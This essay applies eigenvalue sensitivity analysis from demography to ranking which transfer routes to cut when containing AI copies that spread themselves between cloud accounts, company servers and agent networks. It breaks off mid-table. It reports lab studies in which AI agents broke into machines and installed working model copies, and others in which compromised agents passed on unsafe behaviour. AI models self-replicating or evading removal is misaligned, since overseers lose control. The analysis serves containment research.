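# Allocating containment of AI copy spread with eigenvalue sensitivity and elasticity

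## AI copies, platforms and the threshold for growth

Eigenvalue sensitivity analysis comes from demography, the study of how populations grow and change in make-up. A demographer divides a population into classes such as ages, life stages or regions, writes down the rate at which members of each class give rise to members of every other, and calculates which rates most affect the growth of the whole population. Ecologists mostly use the method to help declining species, but it could also be used to stop a population from growing, such as AI systems that start copies of themselves on several kinds of machine. This use is still mostly a proposal. No measurements of the rates for AI copies seem to have been published, so the cloud-and-server numbers below are invented for illustration.

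Here, a copy is a running AI model, together with the software that lets it act, that could in principle start further copies. A stored file of model weights, the numbers that training produces, becomes a copy only when something runs it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which treats AI systems mathematically as a biological population. They count active systems that can help to add more, and they count a controller and its internal subagents as one. Their definition also includes existing systems that the population recruits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the word self-replication for an agent that deploys its weights, code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. A model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) did this across four virtual machines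 on three continents.

A platform is a class of places where copies run, such as cloud accounts, company servers or home machines. The model treats all copies on one platform as alike.

### One rate for everything

Crawley and Tanaka start from the simplest model of spread, which has no platforms. Each copy makes one attempt per interval to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members each interval. A population of N copies therefore gains κqN and loses μN, so it grows when q exceeds μ/κ. If each success adds two copies and a tenth of the population is lost per interval, more than 5% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. This threshold doesn't depend on N, because gains and losses are both proportional to N.

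This works if every copy has the same prospects, but copies on different platforms probably would not. A provider might close a misused cloud account within days, while a copy on a neglected company server might run for months and have better access to other machines. An average over both depends on where the copies were when someone measured it. It also doesn't show which route between platforms the growth depends on, which a defender needs to know.

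### The transfer matrix

The remedy is to replace the single rate with a table. Suppose there are two platforms, cloud accounts and company servers, and let one step be a fixed period of a week. The constructed rates are:

| | per copy on a cloud account now | per copy on a company server now |
|---|---|---|
| copies on cloud accounts next week | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| copies on company servers next week | 0.2 | 0.5 |

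This is the transfer matrix, A. Each column is a source and each row is a destination, so the entry a_ij is the expected number of copies on platform i at the next step for each copy on platform j now. The 0.8 covers both the chance that a cloud copy is still running in a week and any new copies it has started on other cloud accounts. The 0.9 means that ten copies on company servers lead, on average, to nine copies on cloud accounts a week later.

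Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness*, read their matrices from column to row for both plants and mammals. The classes can also be places. *Sensitivity analysis on the declining population in Japan* tracks people by region as well as age, with migration between the regions. Some papers on AI agents put sources in the rows instead, and anyone who borrows numbers from them has to transpose the table first.

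Multiplying each column by the number of copies on its platform and adding along the rows gives the projected population one week later. If 100 copies start on cloud accounts and none on servers, after one week there are 0.8 × 100 = 80 on cloud accounts and 0.2 × 100 = 20 on servers. After two weeks there are 0.8 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 82 on cloud accounts and 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 26 on servers. The next table continues this projection and repeats it for 100 copies that all start on company servers. Each sum lists cloud accounts first, then servers.

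| Week | Start on cloud accounts | Growth factor | Start on company servers | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 | | 0 + 100 = 100 | |
| 1 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 1.00 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 82 + 26 = 108 | 1.08 | 117 + 43 = 160 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 89.0 + 29.4 = 118.4 | 1.10 | 132.3 + 44.9 = 177.2 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 97.7 + 32.5 = 130.2 | 1.10 | 146.3 + 48.9 = 195.2 | 1.10 |

The two outbreaks have identical rates and differ only in their starting platform. In the first week, the left-hand population stays level and the right-hand one grows by 40%, so that week alone would mislead an observer about later growth. Within about three weeks, both populations grow by 10% a week, with three quarters of their copies on cloud accounts.

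### What λ, w and v mean

Three quantities describe the settled pattern. The dominant eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the population eventually multiplies each step, here 1.1. The expected population grows when λ is above 1 (supercritical) and shrinks when λ is below 1 (subcritical).

The stable distribution, w, is the set of shares that the platforms settle into, here 0.75 and 0.25. It is the right eigenvector of A, which means that multiplying A by w gives 1.1w.

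The reproductive value, v, is how much one copy on each platform contributes to later numbers. *Age × stage-classified demographic analysis* interprets it as the relative eventual size of populations that begin with a single individual of each type. In the table, the outbreak that began on servers is 1.5 times the size of the one that began on cloud accounts by week four (195.2 against 130.2), and the ratio stays there. A server copy therefore has 1.5 times the reproductive value of a cloud copy, although servers hold only a quarter of the population. Algebraically, v is the left eigenvector, so multiplying the matrix by v from the left gives 1.1 times v. Only the ratio matters, so we can write v as (2, 3), with the cloud value first.

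The settling down has a simple cause. A two-platform matrix has two eigenvalues, and here the second is 0.2. For the outbreak that starts on cloud accounts, the number of cloud copies after t weeks is exactly

66.7 × 1.1^t + 33.3 × 0.2^t

The first term is the settled pattern, and the second is the remaining effect of the starting conditions, which shrinks by four fifths every week. Jaggi and colleagues similarly split populations with any number of classes into a part that follows the stable distribution and a part that fades relative to it. The closer the second eigenvalue is to λ in size, the longer the fading takes and the less reliable an early growth rate is as an estimate of λ.

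### What the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees

In work of 1907 and 1912, Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius showed that a matrix has such a λ, with eigenvectors that have no negative entries, if it meets two conditions. Without negative entries, an eigenvector can be read as shares of a population. The first condition is that no entry of the matrix is negative, which is always true of expected numbers of copies. The second is that every platform can be reached from every other, directly or through other platforms.

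Under those conditions, A has a positive real eigenvalue λ that no other eigenvalue exceeds in size. Its eigenvectors w and v are unique apart from scale and have only positive entries. Lowering any non-zero entry of A lowers λ, so every successful cut helps at least a little.

Convergence to w requires a slightly stronger condition. If every copy left its platform at every step, the population could alternate between two platforms forever. A single non-zero diagonal entry is enough to prevent this. Such an entry means that some copies stay on their platform or start others there.

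The reachability condition is the one likely to fail in practice. If the example also included home machines that received copies from cloud accounts but never sent any back, each copy on a home machine might leave fewer than one successor, yet the number of these copies would keep growing for as long as the cloud population grew and supplied them. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) works through this case with an authorised population that multiplies by a factor above 1 and an unauthorised one that would shrink on its own. The unauthorised population eventually grows at the authorised population's rate. An outbreak that began on a home machine would die out there, so the reproductive value of home machines is zero. A defender who blocked all transfers to home machines would protect their owners but leave λ unchanged.

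### Growth that neither platform sustains alone

In the constructed matrix both diagonal entries are below 1. Cut off from company servers, the cloud population would shrink by 20% a week; cut off from cloud accounts, the server population would halve. Together they grow. There is a short test for when this happens. Write the matrix as

| | from platform 1 | from platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to platform 1 | a | b |
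| to platform 2 | c | d |

with a and d both below 1. Then λ is above 1 exactly when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

The dominant eigenvalue is the larger solution of (λ − a)(λ − d) = bc, and it is at least as large as both a and d. In that range, the left-hand side increases with λ. It equals (1 − a)(1 − d) at λ = 1, so if bc is larger than that, the dominant eigenvalue must be above 1. In the example, bc is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

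Following one copy around the loop helps explain the inequality. A copy on a cloud account and its successors that stay on cloud accounts run for a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 weeks. At 0.2 per week, they send one copy to company servers. That copy and its successors on the servers run for a total of 2 weeks and send back 0.9 copies per week, or 1.8 in all. One cloud copy therefore becomes 1.8 after one loop, which equals bc divided by (1 − a)(1 − d).

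*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the test for a related problem, the spread of a hidden compromise among AI agents that are already running. In its invented example, the within-class rate is 0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for more isolated ones, and the crossing rates are 0.40 and 0.55. Each class looks safe on its own, but the product of the crossing rates is 0.220, above the threshold of 0.1375, and λ is 1.092. The paper then lowers all four entries, including the crossing rates to 0.08 and 0.10, and λ falls to 0.381 with no entry at zero. Cadotte has a symmetrical case with 0.75 on the diagonal, 0.5 off it, and a λ of 1.25. These algebraic examples show that testing each platform separately can't establish that copies will die out, but they don't show how often real platforms would combine in this way.

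The same effect occurs in animals that live in separate patches. In *Connectivity, Cycles, and Persistence Thresholds in Metapopulation Networks*, Artzy-Randrup and Stone (2010) modelled marine populations whose young drift between sites. Populations that would each die out alone can persist together if enough of the young, or their descendants, return to the site where they started. If there are no return loops and no young settle at home, the whole network goes extinct. Links that belong to no loop have no effect on persistence. In one example network, removing a single critical link lowered the dominant eigenvalue from about 1.5 to 1.

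The test assumes that the rates stay fixed as the number of copies changes. Crawley and Tanaka doubt this, because copies that work together may succeed more often. In one of their illustrations, a population of 16 shrinks, but the same systems under the same conditions would grow if more than about 463 of them were active at once. A matrix estimated from a small population could therefore give a λ below 1 that would not hold for a large one. Crowded platforms or faster detection would have the opposite effect, slowing growth as the population gets larger.

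### Expected growth and the fate of one outbreak

λ describes expected numbers, which are averages over many possible outbreaks. A single outbreak is a matter of luck, above all while it is small. The first copy may be shut down before it has started another, and then the outbreak is over whatever λ is.

Mathematicians model this with a branching process, in which every copy independently leaves a random number of successors. *Multipartite random graphs with given degrees* (2026) restates the classical result for several types, that extinction is certain if and only if the dominant eigenvalue is at most 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) says that above 1, unsafe behaviour passing between agent sessions has a non-zero chance of causing a large cascade, though that chance can be small. In simulations for *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026),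 where a step is one generation of copying and an agent can start up to eight others, no run reached 100,000 agents at a mean of 0.9 successors, while 21% did at a mean of 1.1.

So about four in five of those supercritical outbreaks died out. At 1.1 successors per agent, the expected size after 50 generations from one founder is about 117, but that is an average over a large majority of outbreaks that have fallen to zero and survivors that average well over 500.

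The two-platform example behaves similarly. If the number of copies that each copy leaves on each platform follows an independent Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of unconnected chance events), an outbreak takes off about 15% of the time when it starts from one cloud copy and about 22% when it starts from one server copy. Starting with ten copies raises those chances to roughly 81% and 92%. A defender who has seen three or four small outbreaks disappear has therefore learned little about whether λ is below 1.

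### Which rates to cut first

Bringing λ below 1 is still the natural target, since it makes extinction certain in the model however many copies are already running. The defender can work on four rates in the example, and dozens with a realistic number of platforms, but equal cuts to different rates don't reduce λ equally. Cutting the flow from cloud accounts to company servers by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the product bc to 0.09, just under the threshold of 0.10, and λ to about 0.985. Cutting the flow in the other direction by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.8, lowers bc only to 0.16 and λ to about 1.08.

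The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first cut halves a rate while the second removes only a ninth of one, and halving may take far more resources. A defender can try every option by hand with two platforms, but ten platforms give a matrix with up to a hundred entries. Together, w and v give the effect of a small cut in any one of those entries. Given limited staff, money and time, which transfer rates should the defender cut first?

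## Building the matrix of transfer rates from evidence

Ranking the transfer rates requires a complete matrix. To build it, researchers must decide which platforms to treat separately and how long a time step lasts, and then find a number for every entry. They have measured some of the necessary quantities for AI systems, but only in laboratories, and some of the experiments concern the spread of behaviour rather than copies.

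### Which platforms to separate

Since the model treats all copies on one platform as alike, each platform should group places where copies try to spread, succeed and survive at similar rates. If the places differ, the matrix entry can change as the mix of copies changes. In a hypothetical example, "company servers" covers 50 copies on monitored machines, where 20% survive each week, and 50 on neglected machines, where 80% do. In the first week, half of the 100 copies survive: 10 on monitored machines and 40 on neglected ones. In the second week, 68% of those survive, although the survival rate on each kind of machine is the same as before. Treating monitored and neglected machines as separate platforms would avoid the problem.

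Splitting places into more platforms means estimating more entries. A matrix for five platforms has 25 entries, and one for ten has 100. Two places can be grouped as one platform if copies have similar prospects in both and a defender would treat them the same way.

Hardware determines some of the boundaries, because a machine can host a copy only if it has enough memory to run the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research tested models that needed one or two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The smaller models fell below 40 billion parameters, which the research institute Epoch AI uses as the limit for a high-end consumer card, so home machines could be a platform for them but not for much larger ones. Cadotte also cites Anthropic's contained tests, published in October 2026, of steps towards spreading without access to a data centre.

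Security settings can matter more than the kind of machine. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how a malicious instruction spread between AI agents that were already running. When they confined the agents' tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes afterwards, the attack never succeeded. None of the 82 readable public configuration files they examined had the sandbox switched on. A model of that ecosystem should put agents with and without a sandbox in separate classes, even if they run on identical machines. Copies of different AI models may also need separate classes, since Palisade's success rates ranged from 0% to 81% across models.

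### What a step is

A step can be a fixed period, such as the week in the constructed example, or one generation of copying, and the choice changes what belongs on the diagonal.

In a weekly matrix, the diagonal must include old copies that are still running, as the 0.8 for cloud accounts does. Otherwise, every copy would disappear from the model after a week. Each entry in a generation matrix counts all the new copies that one copy starts on a platform in its lifetime. Survival affects how many copies it has time to start, but the old copy is not counted in the next generation.

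To convert the weekly matrix into a generation matrix, we have to separate survival from copying. Suppose the weekly 0.8 from cloud accounts to cloud accounts is a 75% chance of survival plus 0.05 new copies, and the 0.5 from company servers to company servers is all survival. A cloud copy then lasts 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 weeks on average, and a server copy lasts 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 weeks. Over its life, a cloud copy starts 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 copies on cloud accounts and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on servers. A server copy starts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on cloud accounts and none on servers.

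The dominant eigenvalue is 1.100 per week and 1.304 per generation. The two values are always on the same side of 1 as long as no copy lasts forever, but the ranking of the entries can depend on which value is used. The next table shows λ after a 10% cut in one entry at a time.

| Entry | Weekly value | Weekly λ after the cut | Generation value | Generation λ after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
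| Cloud to cloud | 0.8 | 1.048 | 0.2 | 1.293 |
| Cloud to servers | 0.2 | 1.080 | 0.8 | 1.243 |
| Servers to cloud | 0.9 | 1.080 | 1.8 | 1.243 |
| Servers to servers | 0.5 | 1.084 | 0 | no entry to cut |

The cloud-to-cloud entry ranks first in the weekly ranking but last among the non-zero entries in the generation ranking, because most of the weekly entry is survival. A 10% cut removes 0.08, which is more than all the new copying in that entry, so a defender could achieve it only by removing cloud copies faster. Cutting just the new copies by 10% lowers the weekly λ to only 1.097, and the two rankings no longer disagree. In the generation matrix, faster removal shrinks the whole cloud column, because shorter-lived copies have less time to start others anywhere. Keeping survival and new copies as separate numbers is safest, even when the matrix adds them together.

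Either kind of matrix assumes that the rates stay the same from step to step. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules alone would drive a population to extinction, yet alternating them doubles it every generation. As a constructed version, suppose that in odd weeks each cloud copy leaves two copies on servers, in even weeks each server copy leaves two on cloud accounts, and no other copies survive. Either rule alone ends the outbreak within two weeks. If the outbreak starts on cloud accounts in an odd week, alternating the rules doubles it every week, although the average of the two matrices has a λ of exactly 1. If defences follow a regular cycle, a step should cover the whole cycle.

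### What goes into an entry

For a fixed period, the expected number of new copies on platform i per copy on platform j is

attempts per copy × chance of success × copies per success × chance that a new copy is still running at the end of the step

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy makes 2.5 attempts a week, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, each success produces one new copy, and each new copy has an 80% chance of lasting until the end of the week. The transfer rate is then 2.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. Diagonal entries also include the share of old copies still running. A copy that moves instead of copying itself also lowers the diagonal entry of the platform it leaves.

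For a generation, the entry is

attempts per day × chance of success × copies per success × average days before removal

Removal here means any end to a copy's activity. Crawley and Tanaka count copies as removed if they exhaust their computing budget or lose access to resources, or if defenders detect them or shut them down. A defender who measures only the time to deliberate shutdown will therefore overestimate how long copies last.

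The chance of success has to cover the whole sequence from finding a machine to running a working copy. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this sequence into obtaining resources, extracting model weights, installing them on other computers and keeping them running there. In its 2025 tests, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, where the score was the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a 7% chance per try is enough to reach 50%. The tasks were also separate, so the scores don't show how often a model would complete the whole sequence.

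### Palisade's success rates

Palisade tested the full sequence in May 2026. It prompted an AI agent to break into a named machine and install a working model there. The targets were deliberately weak, each with one easily exploited vulnerability and no defences such as intrusion detection. An attempt succeeded if the newly installed model answered a request.

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Palisade could use only through those companies' services. Agents running on the Anthropic and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the target.

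| Model running the attempt | Model installed | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
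| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Palisade's headline rates exclude refusals. Each matrix entry is an average over all copies, including any that refuse, so the rates in the last column are a closer match. The headline rates would be the better choice if someone had already retrained the model to remove refusals, which is possible with an open-weight model.

Breaking into a machine was often much easier than installing a copy on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working model in only two. A matrix entry based on break-ins would be far too high.

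Palisade then tested whether copies could continue the process. The researchers saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, restarted the copy there and gave it a new target. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% at this second hop (10 of 114) and 6% at the third (6 of 94). Each hop had different targets, so the falling success rate could reflect less capable copies, harder targets, or both.

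In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one virtual machine to three others without human help in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. Palisade had set up each machine so that the next target was at a known address. This shows how fast a successful chain can run against prepared targets, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate how often chains succeed.

### Why these rates are not matrix entries

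These are all chances of success per attempt. The researchers supplied the targets, started the attempts and ended the experiments, so they did not measure how many attempts a copy would make on its own or how long the copy would last. Palisade expects finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

With the same measured success rate, the missing numbers can put the result far above or far below the threshold for growth. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy lasts ten days and succeeds at the third-hop rate of 6 in 94. If it finds a suitable target every hour, it makes 240 attempts and leaves about 15 successors. If it finds one a week, it leaves about 0.09.

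The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is even further from a growth rate, because the Opus agent installs a copy of Qwen rather than another Opus agent. That copy goes on to install more copies of Qwen, and none of them starts an Opus agent. Opus could therefore start an outbreak, but the later growth of the Qwen population would depend on Qwen's own success rate. The 81% belongs in the matrix entry from Opus to Qwen, which is not part of any loop.

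Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two outside experts. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, saw a series of fairly standard intrusion steps and considered ransomware and stolen credentials more urgent problems. He added that a large language model is much harder to copy than a small computer worm. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" and considered the new part to be the rise in Anthropic's success rate from 6% to 81% within a year. A matrix built on success rates that change this quickly soon goes out of date.

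Live Science also reports that the experts think sending hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Palisade accepts that such transfers are visible, but replies that large model files and new AI servers are routine in machine-learning infrastructure. Both could be right, because a transfer of 119 gigabytes, the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights, may stand out in an ordinary office but go unnoticed in an AI company's data centre. This is a good reason to give the two places separate columns, with different removal times.

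### A matrix for behaviour that spreads

A paper of September 2026 by Wu and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab has a matrix with the same structure as a generation matrix for copies:

K_ba = (contact rate from a to b / removal rate of a) × adoption probability

The types a and b are families of AI models, where a is the source and b is the destination. Dividing the contact rate by the removal rate gives the expected number of contacts before removal. To use made-up numbers, a session that contacts two others a day and has a removal rate of 0.5 a day makes four contacts on average. If 40% of the recipients adopt its behaviour, the entry is 1.6.

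Unsafe behaviour spreads here when one running session passes a plan or partly completed work to another, which continues it. No weights are copied, and no new copy starts. "Removal" includes a session correcting itself, so the AI system may keep running afterwards. The formula also applies to copying if we replace adoption with the successful start of a copy, but the measured adoption rates do not carry over.

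Wu and colleagues measured part of the process with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated work tasks. The agent received either a normal task, a direct harmful request, or the history of a session already carrying out that request, with the instruction to continue. A protected log recorded any prohibited action the agent carried out. Across the four main model set-ups, harm rates were 0–5% on normal tasks, 10–90% after direct requests and 40–95% after exposure to the unsafe history.

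So a low rate on normal tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after exposure. But each task ran only once per condition, and the unsafe histories came from a modified model rather than naturally occurring failures. The experiment also stopped after one handover, so it did not test whether the recipients would pass the behaviour on. Even a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. According to the paper, estimating the contact rate, the removal rate and the matrix itself still requires experiments on instrumented groups of agents.

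In the same paper, researchers examined public set-ups for testing AI agents and found that two supposedly separate runs of one common tool could exchange data over a shared network. Disabling the network for the receiving run stopped this. The test didn't show that agents would find the connection by themselves, so it gives no contact rate, but it does show that someone has to test a route before entering zero for it in the matrix.

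### How much an assumed contact rate decides

Zhang and colleagues go further and calculate growth figures. In 2,250 trials with five AI models, they measured success rates of 40% to 84% for one agent fully infecting another. They assumed that every infected agent contacts five others per cycle, so each causes between 2.00 (5 × 0.40) and 4.20 (5 × 0.84) new infections per cycle. With one contact per cycle, the same measurements give 0.40 to 0.84. As with the Tencent matrix, the infection passes between agents already running and copies no weights.

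These figures count new infections per cycle and leave out infected agents that remain infected. The researchers therefore also calculated a ratio of the infection rate to the removal rate, where growth again requires a value above 1. With an assumed 5% removal per cycle, the ratio is 21 to 32. Their formula gives the following values under other assumptions:

| Assumed contacts per cycle | Assumed removal per cycle | Ratio at 40% success | Ratio at 84% success |
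|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 30 depending on the assumptions, but by a factor of less than two between the least and most vulnerable models. Large values such as 32 mostly result from the guess that 95% of infected agents escape removal in each cycle.

The order of events within a cycle can determine whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. Suppose the success rate is the average of 63%, with one contact per cycle and 50% removal. If removal affects new and old infections alike, each infected agent leaves (1 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.815 infected agents after one cycle, and the outbreak shrinks. If new infections cannot be removed until the next cycle, each infected agent leaves 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13, and the outbreak grows. This is why the formula for a weekly entry includes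 the chance that a new copy is still running at the end of the step.

Attempts also need a careful definition, because each AgentWorm trial allowed up to three attempts on the same agent. Against the most resistant model, the attack succeeded in 22% of first attempts and 40% of trials. Three independent attempts at 22% would have succeeded in about 53% of trials. Repeated attempts on one target therefore add less than the first-attempt rate suggests, presumably because some targets resist every time. A matrix entry based on this kind of experiment should multiply the success rate per target by the number of different targets, without counting retries.

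### The missing numbers

No one seems to have published a matrix of measured transfer rates for AI copies. The experiments described here leave out most of what a defender would need to build one: how many suitable targets a copy finds on each platform, how often it succeeds against ordinary defended machines, and how long it lasts before removal.

The evidence on removal is especially thin. Palisade cites a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median time to detect an intrusion at ten days. That figure measures detection, not removal, and it doesn't cover how quickly a cloud provider closes a misused account. A generation entry also depends on the mean rather than the median. A few copies that run unnoticed for a year could account for much of the copying while hardly affecting the median.

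It is also unclear whether rates from small tests would apply to large outbreaks. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks for groups of at most 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

Weekly counts of the copies on each platform would help estimate the matrix, but only until the population settles into its stable distribution. With two platforms, the matrix has four unknown entries, and each weekly change gives two equations. In the constructed example, the first three counts for the outbreak on cloud accounts (100 and 0, then 80 and 20, then 82 and 26) are enough to calculate all four entries. Once the population has settled, every new count repeats the same information, and many different matrices fit those counts equally well, including some with very different flows between the platforms.

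A defender who starts counting late therefore needs records of which copy started which, with the time and platform of each start and removal. Wu and colleagues want similar tracking for unsafe behaviour, so that investigators can tell transmission from failures that arose independently. Incomplete records may still be useful, because *Bounds on R₀ and final epidemic size* (2026) derives limits on λ for epidemics where only part of the generation matrix is known.

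## Calculating which transfer rates matter most

Once the matrix is complete, a defender can use the stable distribution w and the reproductive value v to rank all its entries in a single calculation, instead of lowering each rate in turn and recalculating λ. The two vectors also show why one rate matters more than another.

### Counting lost descendants

In the constructed matrix for cloud accounts and company servers, a step is one week, λ is 1.1, w is (0.75, 0.25) and v is (2, 3). A settled population of 1,000 copies therefore has 750 on cloud accounts and 250 on company servers. Its total reproductive value is 750 × 2 + 250 × 3 = 2,250.

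Suppose a defender lowers the cloud-to-server rate by 0.01, from 0.20 to 0.19. The following week, company servers have 750 × 0.01 = 7.5 fewer copies than they otherwise would. Each of those counts for 3, so the loss is 22.5, or 0.01 of the total, and λ falls by 0.01.

Lowering the server-to-cloud rate by the same amount prevents only 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 copies, each with a weight of 2. The weighted loss is 5 out of 2,250, so λ falls by about 0.002.

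The fall in λ per unit cut is the sensitivity of that entry:

s_ij = v_i w_j / Σ v_k w_k

The source is j and the destination is i. A route matters when many copies are at its source and a copy at its destination has many descendants. Caswell (2010) interprets the formula the same way in *Reproductive value, the stable stage distribution, and the sensitivity of the population*. The sum in the denominator cancels the scale of v and w.

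### Deriving the formula

The counting argument ignores the fact that a cut also shifts the shares of copies on each platform. Caswell's derivation shows why that shift doesn't matter when the cut is small. It starts from the equations that define the two eigenvectors:

Aw = λw and vᵀA = λvᵀ

The superscript T turns v from a column into a row. If the matrix changes by a small amount ΔA, then λ changes by Δλ and w by Δw, and the new values must satisfy the first equation again:

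(A + ΔA)(w + Δw) = (λ + Δλ)(w + Δw)

Multiplying this out gives four terms on each side. Aw on the left cancels λw on the right. ΔAΔw and Δλ Δw are each products of two small changes, so they are negligible. That leaves

AΔw + ΔAw = λΔw + Δλ w

The shift Δw is still unknown. To remove it, multiply both sides by vᵀ from the left:

vᵀAΔw + vᵀΔAw = λvᵀΔw + Δλ vᵀw

Because vᵀA equals λvᵀ, the first term on the left equals the first term on the right, and both disappear. Dividing what remains by vᵀw, which is the sum Σ v_k w_k, gives

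Δλ = vᵀΔAw / vᵀw

If only the entry a_ij changes, the top line is v_i × Δa_ij × w_j. Dividing by Δa_ij gives the sensitivity formula, which is exact in the limit as the change approaches zero.

When a measure changes several entries at once, the last equation estimates the change in λ by multiplying each entry's change by its sensitivity and adding the results. Suppose, as in the earlier constructed split, that the cloud-to-cloud rate of 0.8 is made up of 0.05 from new copies and 0.75 from survival. If cloud copies make 10% fewer attempts to copy themselves, the cloud-to-cloud rate falls by 0.005 and the cloud-to-server rate by 0.02. The sensitivities of those entries are 0.667 and 1.000, so λ should fall by 0.005 × 0.667 + 0.02 × 1.000 = 0.0233. Recalculating λ from the new matrix gives a fall of 0.0238.

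### Where the formula came from

In 1966, William Hamilton derived an early version of the sensitivity formula to study why organisms age. He found that a population's growth rate is less sensitive to death and fertility rates at later ages, unless the population is shrinking. He concluded that natural selection acts only weakly against harmful mutations that take effect late in life, and that ageing is therefore inevitable.

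Lloyd Demetrius worked out the sensitivities for a model with discrete age classes in 1969. According to Caswell, Leo Goodman was apparently the first to express them in terms of the stable age distribution and reproductive value, in 1971. Caswell's 1978 paper extended the result from ages to classes of any kind, so platforms can take the place of ages. He found the derivation in the proceedings of an engineering conference, but it goes back to Carl Jacobi in 1846. De Kroon and colleagues added elasticity, the proportional version of sensitivity, in 1986.

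Ecologists soon used the method to choose between interventions. In 1987, Crouse and colleagues showed that the growth of a loggerhead turtle population depended much more on the survival of turtles at sea than on the survival of eggs and hatchlings, which conservationists had concentrated on protecting. Their work led to a US policy of fitting shrimp nets with devices that let turtles escape.

### Networked and isolated agents

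The invented example in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* is small enough to work through by hand. Its classes are networked agents (N), which can write messages or shared files, and more isolated agents (S), which use some of what the networked agents produce. Each rate is the expected number of agents that one compromised agent newly compromises before someone removes it, so each step is one generation.

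The paper puts sources in the rows. Transposed to put them in the columns, its matrix is

| | from networked (N) | from isolated (S) |
|---|---|---|
| to networked (N) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| to isolated (S) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The dominant eigenvalue is 1.092, as before. If the first entries of w and v are both set to 1, the first row of Aw = λw gives 0.75 + 0.55w_S = 1.092, so w_S is 0.623. The first column of vᵀA = λvᵀ gives 0.75 + 0.40v_S = 1.092, so v_S is 0.856. The sum Σ v_k w_k is 1 + 0.856 × 0.623 = 1.533.

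Once the shares settle, about 62% of compromised agents are networked, and each networked agent contributes more to later numbers than an isolated one. The next table gives the sensitivities and checks them by recalculating λ after a cut of 0.01 in each entry. The last column gives the elasticities:

e_ij = a_ij s_ij / λ

An elasticity of 0.448 means that a 1% cut in the rate lowers λ by about 0.448%.

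| Route | Rate | Sensitivity | Fall in λ after a cut of 0.01 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.75 | 0.652 | 0.0065 | 0.448 |
| N to S | 0.40 | 0.558 | 0.0056 | 0.204 |
| S to N | 0.55 | 0.406 | 0.0041 | 0.204 |
| S to S | 0.45 | 0.348 | 0.0035 | 0.143 |

Spread among networked agents ranks first in both sensitivity and elasticity. Of the two crossing routes, N-to-S has the higher sensitivity because there are more agents at its source, which outweighs the lower reproductive value at its destination.

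Reproductive value does not affect the ranking when one copy on any platform leaves the same total number of successors. Every column of the matrix then has the same sum, which equals λ, and all entries of v are equal, so sensitivity depends only on how many copies are at the source of a route. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves that λ equals the column sum for errors that spread between AI agents, assuming that every sender has the same total exposure to divide among its recipients and that all recipients are equally susceptible.

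### When sensitivity and elasticity disagree

In the networked-agent example, the two measures nearly agree. They give very different rankings for the constructed matrix of cloud accounts and company servers:

| Route | Rate | Sensitivity | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud to cloud | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.485 |
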